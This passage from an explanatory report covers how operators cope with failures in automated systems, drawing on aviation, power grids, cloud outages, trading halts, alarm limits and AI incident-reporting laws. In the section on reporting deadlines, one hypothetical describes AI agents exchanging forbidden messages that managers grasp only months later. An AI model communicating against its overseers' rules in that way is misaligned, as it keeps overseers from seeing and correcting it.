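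In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fit better. In one case from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The case supports Perrow's claim about unexpected interactions, but the officer did stop the aircraft in time.

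Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a system that has not had an accident may still have one. But the theory can fit individual cases badly, and it fits the Ohio blackout badly until the last few minutes. Trees growing into power lines are a familiar hazard, and people had an hour to respond. If the computer staff had been in the habit of reporting small failures, they might have told the operators about the servers.

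The flash crash fits better. A program that followed its instructions interacted with thousands of others in a way that its users apparently did not foresee, and the crash was over before regulators could have met. But if the five-second pause caused the recovery, as the regulators believed, even this market's tight coupling was partly a design choice. Good habits are most useful when people have time to talk, so in a cascade that takes only minutes or seconds, an organisation depends mainly on what it built beforehand.

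### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

Recent AI laws require developers to tell governments about serious incidents. The Paypers, a trade news site, compared two of these laws in a November 2026 article on New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers of the most advanced AI 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

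| Event | How long it took | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices in the flash crash | 4.5 minutes | 960 times as long | 4,800 times as long |
| Knight Capital's unintended trades | 45 minutes | 96 times as long | 480 times as long |
| Ohio, from the first major line failure to the cascade | 1 hour | 72 times as long | 360 times as long |

A report on either schedule would have come too late to help stop these events, but it could still warn other companies with the same weakness or help a government respond to an incident that continues for weeks. New York's shorter deadline is better for these purposes, but reports filed that quickly will often contain wrong explanations. Two federal agencies needed 12 days to produce even a preliminary account of the flash crash, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack when their own database was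 at fault. California's 15 days allow a more reliable explanation but delay the warning.

Both periods begin only after the developer has discovered the incident, so neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. It may also be unclear when the developer discovered it. If one team sees AI agents exchanging forbidden messages in May, and managers understand what the messages mean in July, the period could start in either month, depending on whose knowledge counts. An employee who sees the first sign also has to recognize that it might be reportable and know whom to tell. FirstEnergy's computer staff received pager alerts within minutes, but they had no procedure for passing the news to the control room.

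## What helps, and how well it has been tested

Incident reports come too late to help the operator involved. Other remedies work earlier, by improving what operators see, keeping them alert, preparing them for surprises or changing the system so that it requires less of them. Most of the trials were small, and in several the remedy had a drawback as well as a benefit.

### Displays that show more

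Pilots often look at a mode label without noticing that it has changed, so some designers have tried signaling changes through senses other than sight. Sklar and Sarter found in 1999 that pilots noticed more automatic mode changes, and noticed them sooner, when a device on the wrist buzzed. But a pilot can't learn from a buzz what the new mode will do. The captain of Asiana flight 214 could have felt a buzz and still expected the autothrottle to add thrust.

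Displays can also explain what the automation is doing and why, but the explanation takes time to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested such a display with 24 US Army aviators, who did several flying-related tasks on a computer. A program estimated their workload and could take over part of the work. When the screen showed the program's state and reasons, the aviators had a higher workload, monitored the system less well and understood the situation less well than they did without the explanations. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. They tested only one display, on people who were already busy, so the results may not apply to operators with time to read.

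For delayed systems, designers can use a predictive display, which calculates the system's present or future state from old readings and the commands already sent. A person moving a distant mechanical hand sees a drawing of the hand move at once, and the real one follows seconds later. This removes much of the waiting in the move-and-wait strategy. However, the prediction is only as accurate as the model behind it. If a cloud service's queue starts to grow more slowly, a display that still assumes the old rate will show too many requests. Designers can make such errors easier to spot by plotting each late reading against the display's prediction for that moment.

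Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interfaces, which show the physical constraints on a process. At the factory tank, the change in the amount of water stored must equal inflow minus outflow. If 12 litres a second flow in and 9 flow out, the tank should gain 3 litres a second. An ecological interface would draw these quantities together, so the operator could see at a glance that a steady level was wrong. The operator would then know that water was leaking or a meter was faulty, even if nobody had foreseen that fault. At Milford Haven, a display like this could have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving.

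Experiments have mostly found that ecological interfaces help with complicated or unfamiliar problems and make little difference to simple tasks. These interfaces need more sensors than an ordinary display, and designers must analyse each plant separately. A broken flow meter can make the screen show a leak that doesn't exist.

Operators may need help understanding how a system works as well as what it is doing. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had people manage simulated software projects. People who were shown only the results of their decisions (outcome feedback) did poorly. Those who were given guidance in advance (feedforward) did better. Those who were given cognitive feedback, which helps people see how the parts of a task are related and how their own decisions fit those relations, did best.

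In the tank example, outcome feedback would be "the level fell to 2.6 metres". Feedforward might be "wait ten minutes between corrections". Cognitive feedback might show the operator that the level lags the valve by ten minutes and that most of the last five corrections came too soon. This fits Sterman's result that players overcorrected even when the screen showed every number. But a program can show these relations only if someone already knows them, which is easier in a simulation than in a plant with an unknown fault.

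### Keeping operators involved

If people stop checking a reliable machine, designers can make them do its job from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation where an automated routine watched the engines while participants steered and managed fuel. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions and caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then had to watch the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the routine took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than those whose routine had stayed on throughout.

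Giving the ten minutes of manual control only to people who had been monitoring badly also worked. This spares the others an interruption, but it requires a way to measure monitoring, which is hard in a real plant where failures are rare. The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often they would need another one. It also doesn't show whether they had regained some understanding of the engines or had just been reminded to look at them.

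Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control.

| Outcome | Average improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
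| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An improvement of 0.30 standard deviations means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of those without it. That is useful but modest. The safety measure also mixes situation awareness scores with actual recovery from failures. The workload result is less impressive than it looks because some studies compared adaptive automation with fully manual work, and almost any automation should reduce workload in that comparison.

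None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. There is therefore little evidence that adaptive automation prevents the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about most.

Adaptive automation also creates more changes of control for the operator to follow. Johnson found that systems that responded to the operator's state did best, while those that stepped in after poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits. Some operators worried that the system would take over when they made a mistake. In the Army trial, aviators understood the situation better when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the program forced the change. But asking for consent takes time, and an overloaded operator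 may not answer.

A gentler approach directs the operator's attention without taking over. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, describes a program that tracked the eyes of a person supervising five simulated drones. If the person seemed likely to miss a drone heading into danger, the program made the hazard flash. In earlier work this had cut errors by more than half. But when the warning came as soon as a drone was on a dangerous path, people more often saw it, turned to something else and failed to come back in time. When it came later, they more often failed to notice it soon enough.

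The program also depended on good eye tracking. In one experiment, Gartenberg and colleagues had to discard the data from seven of 29 students because the eye tracker had recorded poor data or none. In a control room, the eye tracking would have to work for every operator.

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tried asking people questions while they supervised an automated system. Eight staff and students at Delft University of Technology monitored a fully automated air traffic control simulation. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and the participant had 30 seconds to answer. Some questions only required looking, such as checking whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Others required predicting, such as estimating how long before a conflict between two aircraft became critical.

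After either 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm signaled that the automation had failed, and the participants took over. After the longer wait, their workload jumped less if they had been answering the harder questions, but they did not control the traffic significantly better. The experiment had no condition without questions, so it can't show that asking questions is better than leaving operators alone. Participants also didn't have to notice the failure themselves, because the alarm alerted them. Kim and colleagues concluded that the questions were too distracting for real operations and might be more useful in training.

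### Limits on alarms

Plant operators face the opposite problem when alarms constantly interrupt them. Two widely used guides, EEMUA 191 from a British engineering association and ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 also recommends that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. At Milford Haven, the two operators faced about 250 alarms in ten minutes.

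Averages can hide a flood. Suppose an operator gets 100 alarms in ten minutes and 44 more spread over the rest of the day.

| Measure | Target | This operator's day | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 144 alarms a day | 144 | Yes |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | 1 of 144, or 0.7% | Yes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 100 | No |

Engineers usually reduce the number of alarms by removing those that require no action, grouping those with a common cause and stopping those that switch on and off repeatedly. If the tank's level hovers around a limit of 3.2 metres, the alarm can be set to stay on until the level falls to 3.1 metres, or to sound only after the level has been too high for 30 seconds. This delay prevents many false alarms but leaves operators 30 seconds less to respond to each real one.

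These targets come mostly from industry experience and judgements about how much an operator can handle. They are sensible starting points, but a plant that meets them won't necessarily have fewer accidents. A manager can meet a target by deleting a rare but important alarm. And ten alarms that each need a minute's thought may be harder to handle than twenty that an operator can understand at a glance.

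### Practising surprises

Airlines often train pilots for emergencies they know are coming. In a simulator experiment at Delft, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar small aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same exercises in blocks. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in a mixed order, with varied timing and wind, and did not know what to expect the first time.

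Pilots whose training was unpredictable took longer to identify the failures during practice. But in a later test that combined a slow loss of engine power with a weakening rudder, they understood the problem better and flew better than the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in another surprise test, in which the airspeed reading was wrong. The training therefore seems to have helped pilots apply what they had practised to a new situation, without making them better at surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit.

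Pilots can also learn a procedure for handling surprise. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots to take a breath and relax, read the basic instruments aloud, say what might be wrong and then make a plan. Another 12 pilots practised without the procedure. All 24 then flew four scenarios with failures such as a false stall warning or cargo sliding toward the tail.

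| Share of criteria met | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying responses | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The procedure improved pilots' later decisions, although it did not help them work out what was wrong. For example, more of them avoided extending the wing flaps further after one had jammed. A cautious choice can be right under several diagnoses, so an operator doesn't necessarily have to find the correct diagnosis to act safely.

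But the procedure also interfered with flying. When the cargo slid back and the nose rose sharply, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began reading out instruments before they had recovered control, although Landman and colleagues had told them to fly the aircraft first. The pilots may have been unusually eager to use a procedure they knew was being tested, but an airline could face the same problem with newly trained crews. The team suggested simplifying the procedure and adding "fly" as the first step. Both Delft experiments tested pilots right after training, so neither shows what they would remember a year later.

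### Limiting automatic corrections

Operators can make little use of good training if an automatic system keeps making the situation worse. The AWS outage of October 2025 provides some of the best field evidence for rate limits, because engineers had to impose one by hand. When the database came back at 2:25 AM, a management system had to reconnect to a huge number of physical servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created more attempts.

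Suppose a system can process 100 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 2,000 arrive together. The first 500 succeed and the other 1,500 expire, but the system still spends time on the expired ones. New copies of them join the end of the queue and expire before their turn, so the system stays busy but finishes no more requests. If it accepted only 500 requests every five minutes, it would finish all 2,000 in twenty minutes.

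The AWS engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, at 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 the system had regained contact with every server. Because they took both steps together, we can't tell from the record how much the limit contributed by itself. Limiting work also meant refusing many customers who tried to start new servers, and engineers did not begin relaxing the limits until 11:23. The company is now building a limit that depends on the length of the queue and a test for the failed recovery process.

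AWS is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can take out of service during a failover, to stop health checks from removing too many working machines. Suppose a service needs 70 of its 100 servers to carry its traffic. If 50 fail their health checks, the limit allows the automation to remove only 20.

| | Connections that succeed without a limit | Connections that succeed with the limit |
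|---|---|---|
| The checks are wrong and all the servers work | 71% | 100% |
| The checks are right and 50 servers are broken | 71% | 62.5% |

Without the limit, 50 working servers have to carry enough traffic for 70. With it, 80 servers stay in service, but 30 of them are broken if the checks are right. In this example, the limit is worth having if the chance that the checks are wrong is more than about 24%. It would be strange to assume a chance that high for one failed check, but it is reasonable when half the servers seem to fail at once. These figures assume that overloaded servers turn away the excess traffic, and the limit is worth more if they crash instead.

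The automation could also delay reversals by waiting for two failed checks in a row before removing a server, and two successful ones before returning it. A server whose results strictly alternated between failure and success would then never be removed. But if the checks were 30 seconds apart, a server that had really failed would receive traffic for an extra 30 seconds.

Limits can also cause the swings they are meant to prevent. In the JAS 39 crash, the limited speed of the control surfaces lengthened the delay in the aircraft's response. A rate limit is safest when the controller, or the person using it, accounts for the limit. Otherwise, either may keep commanding corrections that the system has not yet had time to make.

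### Releasing changes gradually

After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare decided to make changes more slowly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software in stages, starting with its employees, and reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. But changes to settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare planned to release these changes the same way it released software.

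Suppose a company sends a change to 1% of its network, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with a ten-minute wait after each step. A fault that appears within ten minutes will affect only 1% of the network, but one that takes an hour to appear will reach all of it. The full release also takes half an hour, which matters when the change is urgent. Cloudflare's December outage, for example, began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw.

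Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company finished the work in April. If a machine can't read a new settings file, it should now keep using the old one. If no old one is available, it should let traffic through without the affected check. For the file that caused the November outage, this would mean admitting some automated visitors to keep websites running.

The company also made emergency access available for 18 important services, because its security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed during both outages. More than 200 people practised using it on April 7. Wider emergency access speeds up repairs but gives an attacker more accounts to target.

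Cloudflare says that these changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because the engineers designed them around the faults involved, but it does not show how the network will handle a different fault. An outage on February 20, 2026, came closer to testing that, and the programme of changes helped cause it.

Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were automating a risky manual task. Some customers use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand on request. The new program was supposed to find the blocks of addresses awaiting removal, but because of a bug, its request returned every block, and it began deleting them all. The engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what the program would do when it ran by itself.

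The program removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks from the internet in 50 minutes before an engineer found it and stopped it. At that pace, removing them all would have taken more than three hours, so a person had time to step in because the program worked through the list gradually. Restoring the last customers took until 23:03, more than five hours after the trouble began, partly because the planned system for quick reversals was not yet in use.

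Cloudflare now plans an automatic circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too quickly or affect too much. At 22 blocks a minute, a limit of 100 blocks would have stopped the program in less than five minutes. Tuber and Trumic do not give the planned limit. A limit that is too low will stop legitimate changes, and staff may get used to overriding it.

### When a trading halt spreads the problem

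Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers. After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators introduced limits on how far each share's price could move. Shares in most large companies generally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent in three minutes, as they did during the crash.

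The SEC counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and funds on August 24, 2015. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. They could not easily calculate that value while some of those shares were paused or not yet trading, and some traders withdrew. Fund prices then fell far below the value of the underlying shares, which caused more pauses. Each pause gave people time to think about one security but removed information that traders needed to price others.

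China had less success with trading halts in January 2016. A new rule stopped all stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On January 7, the index reached both limits within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days of use. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them. The limits were also so close together that trading had little room to recover after the first halt. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so nobody knows how much the rule added to the fall.

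### A better view, a slower system or automatic action

Researchers and engineers disagree about which remedy should come first. Sarter and Woods wanted automation that works with people and gives them better feedback. Perrow's theory supports loosening the connections between parts so that failures spread slowly. Grid engineers often rely on neither, because equipment that protects a power line has to act before anyone could read an alarm.

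Comparing the time available with the time the operator needs settles some of this disagreement. If the factory tank will overflow in five minutes and the operator needs six to respond, a better view of the problem won't be enough. A narrower inlet pipe that gave the operator ten minutes would help, but the tank would refill more slowly every day. An automatic shut-off valve could act in seconds, but if it closed by mistake once a month and stopped the factory for an hour each time, the factory would lose 12 hours a year. The valve would not be worthwhile if it prevented only one eight-hour stoppage a year.

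Cars provide unusually good field evidence on whether a system should only warn the driver or also brake automatically, because millions of them have similar equipment. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such equipment. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. Automatic braking probably helped more because it still worked when the driver reacted late or not at all. Drivers who choose such equipment may differ from others, though this would affect the results for both types of system.

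Spain chose more automatic control after the blackout of April 2025. In June its regulator approved rules that let solar and wind plants adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, instead of absorbing it in fixed proportion to their output. People still set the target voltage, while the plants continuously adjust to meet it. Red Eléctrica also kept more conventional plants running, which made electricity more expensive. These measures directly address the lack of fast voltage control, but it takes time to equip and approve each plant. In October, Red Eléctrica warned of new rapid voltage changes and asked for further temporary rules.

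The strongest argument against relying on automatic action is that automation caused or worsened many of the failures it would have to prevent. At AWS, people ended the connection errors by turning off the automatic failover. The company then switched off, worldwide, the automation that had deleted the database's address, until engineers could fix it. Someone therefore still needs a clear view of what the automation is doing, and enough time, to know when to stop it.

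This argument is strongest when a problem is new and people have minutes or hours to think, as in the Cloudflare outage of February 2026. When the danger is well understood and people have only seconds to react, as when a car is about to hit the one ahead, the argument is weaker, and people can do more by deciding beforehand what the automation may do, within what limits, and how to switch it off.

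The factory also has to check that the tank's shut-off valve still works. Suppose the valve has a 5% chance of jamming in any year, and nobody can tell until it has to close. If the factory tests it once a year, it will be jammed about 2.5% of the time on average. Testing it every month reduces this to about 0.2%, but requires twelve brief interruptions a year.
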